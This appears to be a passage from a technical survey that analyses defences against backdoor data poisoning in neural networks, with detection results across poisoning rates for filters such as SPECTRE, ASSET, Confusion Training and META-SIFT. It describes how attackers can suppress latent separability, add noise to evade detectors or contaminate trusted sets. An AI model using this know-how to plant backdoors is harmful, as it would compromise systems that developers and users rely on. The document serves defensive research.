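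Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the failure in *SPECTRE*, using CIFAR-10 and a one-pixel trigger. They added 125 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in a class, and the backdoor worked on 63% of test images. After they filtered the data with Spectral Signatures and retrained, it worked on 83%. They attribute the rise to removing clean images, but the filter removed only about 190 images in total, so part of the rise may be chance variation between training runs. In a similar test with three triggers, filtering lowered the success rate from 62% to 35%.

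Researchers still use the method from *Spectral Signatures*, which was designed for images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies how to adapt the method's settings to models of program code.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE tries to make rare poison visible by first estimating what the clean data look like. In the example above, the background varied so much that it hid the trigger's effect. If the developer knew the variance of the clean birds, they could rescale both directions so that clean birds had a variance of 1 in each, which statisticians call whitening. If poison made up 5% of the class, the total variance in the trigger's direction would still be 2.2, but it would now be larger than the variance in the background's direction.

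The developer has only the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Whitening by the variance of this mixture would also shrink the trigger's direction and partly hide the poison again. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator of the mean and covariance (the variance in each direction and how the directions vary together), designed to stay close to the clean data's values when a small share of the data is corrupt. In one test with 125 poisoned images, the filter caught 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with the robust version.

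The robust estimator needs far more images than a class contains. Its guarantee assumes that the clean data follow a normal distribution and requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the corrupt fraction. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images, and each image's representation has 4,096 dimensions. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the k directions in which the class varies most. If k is too small, the trigger's direction may be left out, and if k is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. In one experiment, 60 directions were too many.

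The filter then scores each image with a formula that can weigh one direction or many:

score = hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here h is an image's whitened representation, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened representations in the class, and ‖Σ‖ is the variance in the direction in which they vary most. I is the identity matrix, the covariance that perfectly whitened clean data would have. When α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score depends more on the most variable direction.

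Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, a compromise between scoring by a single direction and weighting all directions equally, because either extreme can miss poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images sharing one trigger, scoring by a single direction left 118 of them in the data, while α = 4 left none. With about 60 poisoned images and three different triggers, equal weights left 22 and α = 4 left five.

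To choose k and find the target class, the developer runs the filter on every class with different values of k. Each time, the developer whitens the class again, using only the images the filter would keep, and calculates the average score. The developer then selects the class and k with the highest average and removes images from that class alone, 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned images in it. This avoids emptying the clean classes, but the published procedure cleans only one class, even if several attackers have targeted different labels.

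SPECTRE handles rare poison well in these tests, but it depends on a clean majority as much as Spectral Signatures does. A robust estimator gives little weight to points far from most of the data. When most of the images in a class are poisoned, the estimated mean therefore moves to the centre of the poisoned group, and the estimated covariance describes how the poisoned images vary among themselves.

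Whitening with these estimates makes the poisoned images look ordinary and the clean bird images look extreme. If the poisoned images closely resemble one another, their variance is small, and whitening exaggerates their distance from the clean images further. The high average score may still identify the poisoned class, because the class contains two distinct groups, but the filter would remove the clean images instead of the poisoned ones.

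At a poisoning rate of 20%, the target class holds 14,000 images, 10,000 of them poisoned. The filter removes 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned images, so a developer who knew the true count would ask it to remove 15,000 images, more than the class contains. A developer who guessed 1,000 would remove 1,500 images, probably all clean birds. In the experiments in their main paper, Hayase and colleagues added at most 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 and used the true count to set how many images to remove. They found that the exact multiple made little difference, but that does not help a developer whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

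### Isolating the samples a network learns fastest

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, rank samples by how quickly the network learns them. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the many features that distinguish birds from other animals. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones.

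Simply taking the images with the lowest loss works poorly, because the network soon fits many clean images well too. Li and colleagues therefore change the training objective for the first 20 of 100 epochs, or passes through the data. If ℓ is the loss on a sample, the network minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ, with γ = 0.5

While the loss is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. Once it falls below 0.5, the objective changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss on most clean images near 0.5, but the network learns the trigger so fast that the loss on many poisoned images drops well below that level. After 20 epochs, the developer sorts the whole dataset by loss and isolates the lowest 1%. In one test where 10% of the data was poisoned, all of the isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% without the sign change.

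The ranking doesn't require a clean majority, because it doesn't use a class average that poisoned images could distort, and a higher poisoning rate makes the loss on those images fall even faster. However, the number of images to isolate does depend on the amount of poison. If the developer only deletes the isolated images, the method assumes that no more than 1% of the data is poisoned.

Li and colleagues tested a case where that assumption is wrong. When 10% of the images were poisoned, deleting the isolated 1% and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, because poisoned images equal to about 9% of the original dataset remained. Deleting 20% reduced the rate to 11%, although at least half of the deleted images must have been clean. If half of the dataset were poisoned, at least 37.5% of the images left after deleting 20% would be poisoned.

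They therefore use the isolated images as examples of what the network should unlearn, rather than relying on deletion. This assumes that the poison far exceeds the isolated 1%. A very small attack could also defeat the isolation step. If only 50 of 50,000 images were poisoned, which is enough for some strong attacks, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images would be clean.

The method also assumes that networks learn backdoors quickly, which isn't always true. Alex and colleagues tracked the loss under seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the network learned some backdoors faster than clean images and others more slowly. A filter that flags only images with low loss will miss the slow ones, whatever the poisoning rate. Even among the attacks that Li and colleagues tested, two slowed the fall in loss somewhat.

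### When poison and clean data look alike to the network

The other three filters need the network to represent poisoned and clean images differently, whatever their proportions, and there are good reasons to expect that it will. Tran and colleagues argue that training favours networks that amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label. Their filter could not find the poison when they applied it directly to the pixels. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, clustering the raw images also failed, but clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly.

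Natural variety within a class seems not to hinder these filters much. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and their filter still found nearly all the poison. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. They suggest this is because a network does not have to learn the differences within a class, but must learn to tell the target class from the class the poisoned images came from. That explanation applies to mislabelled poison but not to clean-label poison, which comes from the target class itself.

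Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirm that the two groups separate under a wide range of known attacks. They also show that an attacker who knows about these filters can suppress the separation without controlling training, while keeping the backdoor working and hardly changing ordinary accuracy. Filters that depended on separation then performed poorly, much as the filters based on class centres did against informed attackers.

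Separation can also be poor under attacks that were not designed against a particular filter:

- *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which the target class contained 100 poisoned images and Spectral Signatures was set to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the filter knew which class to examine.
- Li and colleagues used Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10. Both did well against two attacks and poorly against four others, which Li and colleagues attribute to complex triggers that cover the whole image.
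- *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests SPECTRE on an attack against distillation, a technique that condenses a dataset into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

Images with the same trigger can be separable from clean images in one study but not in another. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation. Yet Hayase and colleagues found that Spectral Signatures removed 94% of the poison when 500 images carried such a trigger, and that SPECTRE removed almost all of it even with 125. Separation therefore depends on the network, the amount of poison and how the developer measures separation, as well as on the trigger. If the representations of poisoned and clean images truly overlap,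 any threshold that removes most of the poison will also remove many clean images.

Even when the two groups separate perfectly, the developer cannot tell from their shape which one to delete, as in the hawk and falcon example. The developer could identify the clean group with a few photographs that are known to show birds, provided that the network places them in that group.

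## Detectors that rely on a small trusted set

Detectors with a trusted set compare suspect samples with data known to be clean, so in principle they can work even when most of the training data is poisoned. Semi-verified learning has proven guarantees for simpler models, but the evidence for these detectors is only experimental.

Pan and colleagues give a general reason to expect such a comparison to work. If poisoned samples never occur naturally, the clean and poisoned distributions do not overlap, and a standard result in statistics guarantees that some rule separates them without error at any poisoning rate. The result does not show how to find that rule or how many trusted samples finding it would require.

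### Confusion Training

The filters in the previous section depend on how an ordinarily trained network happens to represent the poison, which an attacker can influence. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, point out that the developer controls training and can use it to force the clean and poisoned samples apart. Their method, Confusion Training, deliberately ruins the network's grasp of the normal task while leaving the backdoor intact:

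1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns the normal task and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches. One batch comes from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the trusted set, with a random wrong label on every image.
3. Run every suspect image through the resulting network, and flag the image if the prediction matches its label.

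In step 2 the network minimises

[ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(mislabelled trusted batch)] / λ

where ℓ is the usual prediction loss and λ is above 2, so the mislabelled images count for more than the suspect ones. A trusted photograph of a frog might carry the label "truck" at one step and "ship" at the next. The network can then no longer connect the look of a frog with any label, and it gets most clean suspect images wrong. No trusted image contains the trigger, so the link between the trigger and "bird" survives. The suspect images that still fit their labels are therefore mostly poisoned.

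The labels have to change at every step, because otherwise the network would memorise them along with the suspect data, and the last step would flag the whole dataset. Excluding the correct label also lowers the false positive rate. With ten classes, a network that guessed at random would match the label of a clean image 10% of the time, and training it against the correct label brings the rate below that.

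Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure for several rounds. After each round they drop the suspect images with the highest loss, which should be clean, and train the next round on the rest. If 5% of the images are poisoned and a round drops half the images, all of them clean, the next round trains on data that are 10% poisoned. This strengthens the backdoor and further weakens the model's performance on its normal task. They also look for classes that seem to contain two groups of images and flag images only in those classes.

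The trusted set can be small. Qi and colleagues used between 250 and 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, too few to train an accurate classifier. They also found that the images need no labels, because the network from step 1 labels them well enough. (Pan and colleagues describe the method as needing at least 2,000 labelled images.)

On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training caught at least 96% of the poison from each of 11 attacks and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. On GTSRB, it caught at least 94% from each of nine attacks. The same researchers had designed two of the attacks to make poisoned and clean images look alike to a network. On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found 96% of the poison from each of these two, while Activation Clustering found none from either and Spectral Signatures found 1% from one and 52% from the other.

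These tests used the lowest poisoning rates Qi and colleagues could manage for each attack, so they provide little evidence about heavy contamination. The flagging rule does not refer to a majority, but Qi and colleagues still assume the attacker controls at most half of the data. Pan and colleagues found that the method failed at high poisoning rates and suggested its settings suit only small amounts of poison.

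The method also fails against Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger strongly resembles the natural features of the target class. Because of this resemblance, random labels disrupt the trigger along with the features, so the network stops fitting the poisoned images too.

### ASSET

ASSET, the detector by Pan and colleagues, alternates between two training steps. The first adjusts a network to lower its loss on a batch of trusted images, and the second raises the loss on a batch of suspect images. Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing in the trusted set resembles the poisoned images, so their loss only rises. After enough rounds, a high loss indicates that an image is poisoned.

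Pan and colleagues also want to clean unlabelled data, so their loss is the variance of the network's scores across the classes, which can be computed without labels. For three classes, scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a variance of zero, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 have a variance of 8. Training therefore leaves clean images with nearly equal scores and poisoned images with one or more extreme scores. When the suspect data have labels, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary prediction loss instead, which separates the two groups faster.

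This simple version fails when poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, fewer than one in ten batches of 200 images contains any poisoned image, so the second step acts almost entirely on clean images. It also fails when the network learns a backdoor slowly. Training must then run so long that the network memorises individual images, giving every trusted image a low loss and every suspect image a high one.

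#### Concentrating the poison

Pan and colleagues solve both problems by picking out the most suspicious images in each suspect batch and raising the loss only on those. To find these images, they train an ordinary network on the suspect data and record its scores for the images in both batches. They then train a very small network on those scores to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones.

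The small network can't tell a clean suspect image from a trusted one, so it gives such images a middling output. It can recognise the poisoned images, which appear in only one of the batches, and gives them an output near 1. If the batches are the same size and the small network is as good as possible, its output for a clean suspect image is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

where r is the poisoned share of the suspect batch. That is 0.49 when 5% of the batch is poisoned, 0.33 at 50% and 0.23 at 70%. The output for a poisoned image is 1 in each case, so this comparison becomes clearer as the poison increases.

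ASSET needs no labels, so it also works on self-supervised pretraining data. Against three attacks on such data, it found 91.5% to 97.4% of the poison and flagged less than 1% of the clean images. Pan and colleagues adapted five older detectors to this setting, and the best of them found 26% of the poison on average.

#### Attackers who know about the detector

Pan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and the trusted set and who added noise to each poisoned image to lower its loss. When the attackers also knew the exact network design, recall fell to between 36% and 98%, depending on the attack. The noise weakened several of the backdoors, and only one of the seven backdoors still worked more than half the time after the developer deleted the flagged images and retrained.

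Making the network unlearn the flagged images brought every attack's success rate to about 3% or less. In one case, where the detector had also flagged 37% of the clean images, unlearning cut ordinary accuracy from 94% to 71%. When the attacker had to guess the network design, the detector's recall stayed above 83%, although one attack caused it to flag 47% of the clean data.

### Why ASSET fails above one half

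ASSET still assumes that at most half of the data are poisoned, because of how it separates high losses from low ones. Fitting two bell curves to the losses, one for clean images and one for poisoned images, works badly when poison is rare, because both curves tend to fit the clean images. Pan and colleagues therefore set aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, which should include all the poison. They fit one bell curve to the other half and flag every image, from either half, whose loss is very unlikely under that curve (a density below 10⁻⁶).

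If 70% of CIFAR-10's training set is poisoned, it has 35,000 poisoned images and 15,000 clean ones. Even if ASSET ranks them perfectly, setting aside 25,000 images leaves 10,000 poisoned ones among the remaining 25,000. The bell curve then covers both groups and becomes so wide that no image looks improbable.

The table shows this for an idealised case in which clean images have losses around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and every poisoned image has a loss of 12.

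| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in the half used for the curve | Centre of the curve | Standard deviation | Loss above which images are flagged | Poison flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | All |
| 51% | 500 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 9.6 | All |
| 52% | 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 12.4 | None |
| 55% | 2,500 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 17.7 | None |
| 70% | 10,000 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 29.4 | None |

At 70%, the developer would keep all 35,000 poisoned images, even though the detector had separated them perfectly from the clean ones. Moving the two groups further apart wouldn't help, because the curve would widen in proportion. In practice the losses of poisoned images vary, so the failure would be less abrupt than in the table.

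A developer could use the trusted set to choose a threshold that does not depend on the poisoning rate. They could hold back some trusted images from training, measure the model's loss on each one afterwards, and set the threshold just above nearly all of those losses.

Modifying ASSET might not be enough, however, because the step that concentrates the poison picks images whose outputs are unusual compared with the median of their batch. When most of a batch is poisoned, the median output belongs to a poisoned image. Pan and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 50%, so we don't know whether a modified ASSET would work at 70%.

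### When the trusted set contains poison

A trusted set removes the need for a clean majority only if the trusted set is itself clean. Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding a few poisoned samples to the trusted sets of five well-known defences. One of them, MNTD, judges whether a trained model has a backdoor. It is scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

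| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned samples | 1 of 100 | Recall | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Detect models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success (97.4% with no defence) | 18.8% | 62.7% |
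| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success (97.4% with no defence) | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy (70.0% with no defence) | 91.2% | 81.8% |

MW-Net, which gives less weight to training samples that appear mislabelled, was the least sensitive to contamination in the trusted set. It kept more than half of its benefit when a fifth of that set was mislabelled. The other four lost most of their benefit at 3% contamination or less.

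Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both reconstruct the trigger, stamp it on some of the trusted images and retrain the model to ignore it. A trusted image that carries the real trigger and the attacker's label instead trains the model to associate the two. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive to such poisoned images because it stamps fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh the stamped ones.

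Confusion Training and ASSET were not among the five, but a contaminated trusted set should harm them too. In Confusion Training, a trusted image with the trigger would receive random labels, which would weaken the link between the trigger and its target. In ASSET, such an image would lower the loss on poisoned samples, while the other step is meant to raise it.

#### A detector that degrades gradually

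A more recent detector, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), performs much better. It examines the inputs to a finished model rather than its training data, so it suits someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know whether a particular input has set off a backdoor.

The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, their losses should rise and fall together. An image classified as an aeroplane because of a trigger relies on different parameters, so its loss should move differently. The detector calculates the correlation between the new input's loss changes and those of each trusted sample, and flags the input if the correlations are low.

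Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested three ways of combining the correlations into a score. The table gives the AUROC of each when part of the trusted set carried a trigger.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all trusted samples | Highest class average | Highest class average, penalising differences in scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
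| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5%, a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Averaging probably explains much of this resilience. In a trusted set of 2,500 images, 5% contamination is 125 bad images, too few to raise an overall average much. If all 125 had the target label, they would make up about a third of the trusted images in that class, which may be why the class averages are affected more.

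The comparison with the frequency detector is limited because the two detectors do different jobs and these figures come from one CIFAR-10 model and one attack. A detector with an AUROC of 0.878 can also miss many triggered inputs if the developer tolerates few false alarms. The new method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a language model with two billion parameters. However, it can work with very little trusted data, and one version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 clean trusted images.

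### Finding clean samples in a poisoned dataset

The safest trusted set is one the developer makes, for example by taking and labelling photographs. A developer who can't do that has to choose samples from the suspect data. Choosing them at random works badly, because when 5% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 is entirely clean only 0.6% of the time. When Zeng and colleagues gave the frequency detector trusted sets chosen at random from data with 5% poison, its recall ranged from 0.2% to 53% across five attacks.

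#### Human inspection

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to see whether human inspection could do better. Each person checked one set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 100 were poisoned by one of 16 attacks. The inspectors wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. They missed 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, 11% when it changed both labels and images, and more than 86% when it changed only images.

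At these error rates, the inspectors would accept about 818 of the 900 clean images in each set of 1,000. If the attack changed only the images, they would also accept at least 86 poisoned ones, so 9.5% of the accepted images would be poisoned, barely less than the original 10%.

If the attack changed labels as well, about 1.3% of the accepted images would be poisoned, which is more than the 0.8% at which I-BAU failed. Inspection becomes less useful as the poisoning rate rises. With the same error rates, about 22% of the accepted images would be poisoned if 70% of all the images were. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might detect poison better in larger photographs.

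Five existing automated methods were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues used them to pick the 100 least suspicious images in each class, and every method did worse than random choice against at least one attack. One method, which picked images close to a reconstructed "typical" image of the class, selected only poisoned images for the target class under the Narcissus attack.

#### How META-SIFT works

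META-SIFT, the method Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data. It looks for a way to split the dataset so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so the method gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Train a network on all the data for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
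2. Make a second pass, in which a small additional network assigns each sample a weight based on its loss. Training alternates between fitting the main network to the weighted data and adjusting the small one so that the samples with low weights have high losses.
3. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds to produce several pairs of networks, usually five.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur every image at random, and let each pair of networks assign it a weight.
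5. Average the weights and take the images with the highest average in each class.

The random changes in step 4 help because they usually don't alter the prediction for a clean image, whereas a poisoned image may get a high weight under one change and a low weight under another.

A network trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data, so a high loss on the other part does not by itself show which part is clean. META-SIFT resolves this by assuming that poison is a minority in every class. Its formal problem statement requires the training part to contain at least half of the data. In practice, the method starts with every sample in the training part and stops early, so that most samples stay there.

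#### How much poison META-SIFT can tolerate

Zeng and colleagues used META-SIFT to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. Against 12 attacks, it selected no poisoned images in any run, even in a test with about 40% contamination. That percentage refers to the whole dataset for four of the attacks and to the target class alone for the other eight. In the standard backdoor attack, about 3,300 relabelled images are added to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class, which makes them 40% of that class but only about 6.7% of the dataset. In a clean-label attack, 40% of the class is 4% of the dataset.

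When half the images in the affected classes were poisoned, the method failed against all 12 attacks. Its selections contained 24% to 63% as much poison as a random choice would, so about 12% to 32% of the images it picked from those classes were poisoned. Judging by the table of contaminated trusted sets, that much poison would disable most of the defences that might use these selections.

When the poisoned share was below one half, the images META-SIFT selected worked as well as a separately supplied trusted set. In tests with I-BAU on traffic signs, attack success rates stayed above 93% with images chosen at random from the poisoned data. They were below 11% with META-SIFT's selections and between 5% and 19% with clean trusted sets.

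META-SIFT reliably finds only a small clean subset, around 5% of the dataset. That is enough for a trusted set but too little to train an accurate model. It withstood attackers who knew the method and used noise to disguise their poisoned data. However, for two of the three attacks tested, the noise largely destroyed the attack's own effect in at least one version.

A developer could use META-SIFT to select a trusted set for ASSET or Confusion Training, but META-SIFT requires most of the samples in each class to be clean. If they aren't, the trusted samples have to come from outside the dataset.

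### FLTrust and malicious clients

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model. Each client trains the current model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the parameters, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates. The server never sees the training data, so it can't filter the data, and a malicious client can send any update. Contamination here means the share of clients that are malicious. Defences that take the median of the updates or discard extreme ones work only if most clients are honest.

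In *FLTrust* (2021), Cao, Fang and colleagues give the server a small trusted dataset. In each round, the server trains on that dataset to produce a reference update, then compares every client's update with it. The weight of a client's update is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the angle is larger than a right angle, the weight is also 0. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the reference update, so that no client can gain influence by sending a very large one, and takes the weighted average.

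FLTrust's rule does not depend on how many clients agree with one another. Cao and colleagues report that, with fewer than 100 trusted examples and between 40% and 60% of clients malicious, the final model was as accurate as one trained by plain averaging with no attack. The malicious clients used attacks designed specifically against FLTrust.

A large malicious group can still have some influence by sending updates that partly agree with the server's. If 60% of clients are malicious and their updates have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the server's update, while honest updates have 0.8, the malicious clients supply 36% of the total weight. If 90% were malicious, they would supply 77%.

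## Measured detection from 0.05% to 50% contamination

In theory, several detectors should fail once poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the target class. Pan and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, using eight detectors on CIFAR-10 at five poisoning rates between 0.05% and 50%. At each rate, they trained a network from scratch on the poisoned data, then counted the poisoned images that remained after each detector removed the images it flagged.

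The experiments used two attacks, BadNets and Blended, which alter images and give them the attacker's label. BadNets stamps a small visible pattern on each one, while Blended overlays a faint picture on the whole image. The experiments tested ASSET, Confusion Training, the four filters that need no trusted data, and two other defences, Beatrix and STRIP. Beatrix examines correlations between a network's activations, and STRIP flags images for which the network's prediction hardly changes when the developer alters them.

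Each cell below gives the number of poisoned images that the detector missed, with its recall in brackets. These are the results for BadNets:

| Detector | 0.05% (25 poisoned) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 20% (10,000) | 50% (25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 25 (0%) | 37 (92.6%) | 109 (95.6%) | 817 (91.8%) | 7,963 (68.1%) |
| SPECTRE | 23 (8%) | 23 (95.4%) | 109 (95.6%) | 170 (98.3%) | 158 (99.4%) |
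| Beatrix | 13 (48%) | 13 (97.4%) | 155 (93.8%) | 113 (98.9%) | 264 (98.9%) |
| Activation Clustering | 22 (12%) | 416 (16.8%) | 238 (90.5%) | 1,086 (89.1%) | 774 (96.9%) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 7 (72%) | 32 (93.6%) | 365 (85.4%) | 4,590 (54.1%) | 1,944 (92.2%) |
| STRIP | 19 (24%) | 446 (10.8%) | 1,866 (25.4%) | 330 (96.7%) | 1,001 (96.0%) |
| Confusion Training | 1 (96%) | 0 (100%) | 20 (99.2%) | 16 (99.8%) | 25,000 (0%) |
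| ASSET | 0 (100%) | 17 (96.6%) | 13 (99.5%) | 7 (99.9%) | 4 (99.98%) |

Most of the older detectors did worse against Blended at 50%:

| Detector | 0.05% (25 poisoned) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 20% (10,000) | 50% (25,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 25 (0%) | 86 (82.8%) | 6 (99.8%) | 226 (97.7%) | 9,568 (61.7%) |
| SPECTRE | 25 (0%) | 44 (91.2%) | 5 (99.8%) | 27 (99.7%) | 1,023 (95.9%) |
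| Beatrix | 22 (12%) | 53 (89.4%) | 803 (67.9%) | 31 (99.7%) | 2,386 (90.5%) |
| Activation Clustering | 25 (0%) | 49 (90.2%) | 866 (65.4%) | 306 (96.9%) | 1,514 (93.9%) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 19 (24%) | 41 (91.8%) | 1,023 (59.1%) | 4,965 (50.4%) | 13,959 (44.2%) |
| STRIP | 23 (8%) | 413 (17.4%) | 2,068 (17.3%) | 1,669 (83.3%) | 10,736 (57.1%) |
| Confusion Training | 2 (92%) | 16 (96.8%) | 33 (98.7%) | 3,659 (63.4%) | 25,000 (0%) |
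| ASSET | 4 (84%) | 2 (99.6%) | 0 (100%) | 13 (99.9%) | 8 (99.97%) |

### More misses, but often higher recall

Pan and colleagues conclude that most existing detectors work better at low poisoning rates and fail as the rate rises. They suggest that more poison makes the network represent clean and poisoned images more alike. They count a defence as failed if more than 30 poisoned images remain, because they found that about 30 were still enough for attack success rates above 30%.

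By that standard, the conclusion holds. Against BadNets, all eight detectors pass at 0.05% contamination, four pass at 1%, two pass at 5% and 20%, and only ASSET passes at 50%. But no detector could have failed at 0.05%, because the dataset contained only 25 poisoned images, and Spectral Signatures passed without finding any of them.

Recall, by contrast, rose for all seven older detectors against both attacks between 0.05% and 5% contamination. Between 5% and 50%, it rose for five of the seven against BadNets and for three against Blended. Only Spectral Signatures and Confusion Training had much lower recall at 50% than at 5% against both attacks. This suggests that poisoned and clean images don't generally become harder to tell apart as the rate rises, because recall should then have fallen for most detectors.

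Some of the figures are also erratic. STRIP's recall against BadNets rose from 25% to 97% between two neighbouring rates, and Anti-Backdoor Learning's fell from 85% to 54% and then rose to 92%. Small differences between detectors, or between one rate and the next, therefore mean little.

### How much recall is enough

Recall measures how well a detector separates the two groups, but a detector with high recall can still leave enough poison in the data for the backdoor to work. Pan and colleagues retrained networks on the data each detector kept. The table shows the results for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time and the network's ordinary accuracy was 93.4%.

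| Detector | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged | Attack success after retraining | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 13 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 94.9% |
| Confusion Training | 20 | 3.7% | 3.4% | 93.1% |
| SPECTRE | 109 | 0.3% | 34.8% | 94.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 109 | 2.9% | 48.4% | 94.5% |
| Beatrix | 155 | 1.8% | 55.6% | 93.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 238 | 40.1% | 81.3% | 76.9% |
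| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 365 | 3.4% | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1,866 | 11.5% | 76.9% | 85.3% |

Pan and colleagues' recall figures for this test imply that SPECTRE missed about 78 poisoned samples and Confusion Training 25, slightly different from their counts. Spectral Signatures removed more than 95% of the poison, but the attack still worked almost half the time.

The limit of 30 images is a rough guide because some triggers are much easier to learn than others. Confusion Training missed 33 of the images poisoned by Blended, and the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded 99.7% of the time with 25 poisoned images and no defence. WaNet, which warps images slightly instead of stamping a pattern on them, needs far more poisoned images. When ASSET missed about 465 of WaNet's 5,000 poisoned images, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time.

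If 30 is the limit, the required recall depends on the poisoning rate. The next table gives the required recall for a dataset of 50,000 images, and shows what would remain if a detector had 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate at every poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Recall needed to leave only 30 poisoned images | Poisoned images kept at 95% recall | Clean images kept | Poisoned share of the kept set |
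|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 25 | 47,025 | 0.05% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 125 | 45,125 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 99.7% | 500 | 38,000 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 99.88% | 1,250 | 23,750 | 5% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 2,250 | 4,750 | 32% |
| 99% | 99.94% | 2,475 | 475 | 84% |

The last column follows from a simple rule. Filtering multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean images by

(1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

which is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, for this detector. At a 50% poisoning rate, one poisoned image for every clean one becomes one for every 19. At 95%, the dataset starts with 19 poisoned images for every clean one, so half of the kept set is poisoned.

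The required recall hardly changes above a 20% poisoning rate, but the number of clean images keeps falling. At 99%, even a perfect detector would leave only 500 images, too few to train an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch. The rows for 90% and 99% are calculated because Pan and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 50%.

### High recall from discarding more data

Pan and colleagues do not report false positives for their tests at different poisoning rates, so high recall at 50% could mean that a detector found the poison or that it flagged most of the dataset. Their other results help show which. In the 5% test above, Spectral Signatures flagged 2,391 poisoned images and about 1,359 clean ones. The total, 3,750, is 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images. The ratio is the same in their other tests of this filter, at poisoning rates from 0.05% to 21%, and in their tests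 of Anti-Backdoor Learning. Pan and colleagues therefore appear to have given both methods the true poisoning rate, which a real developer would not know.

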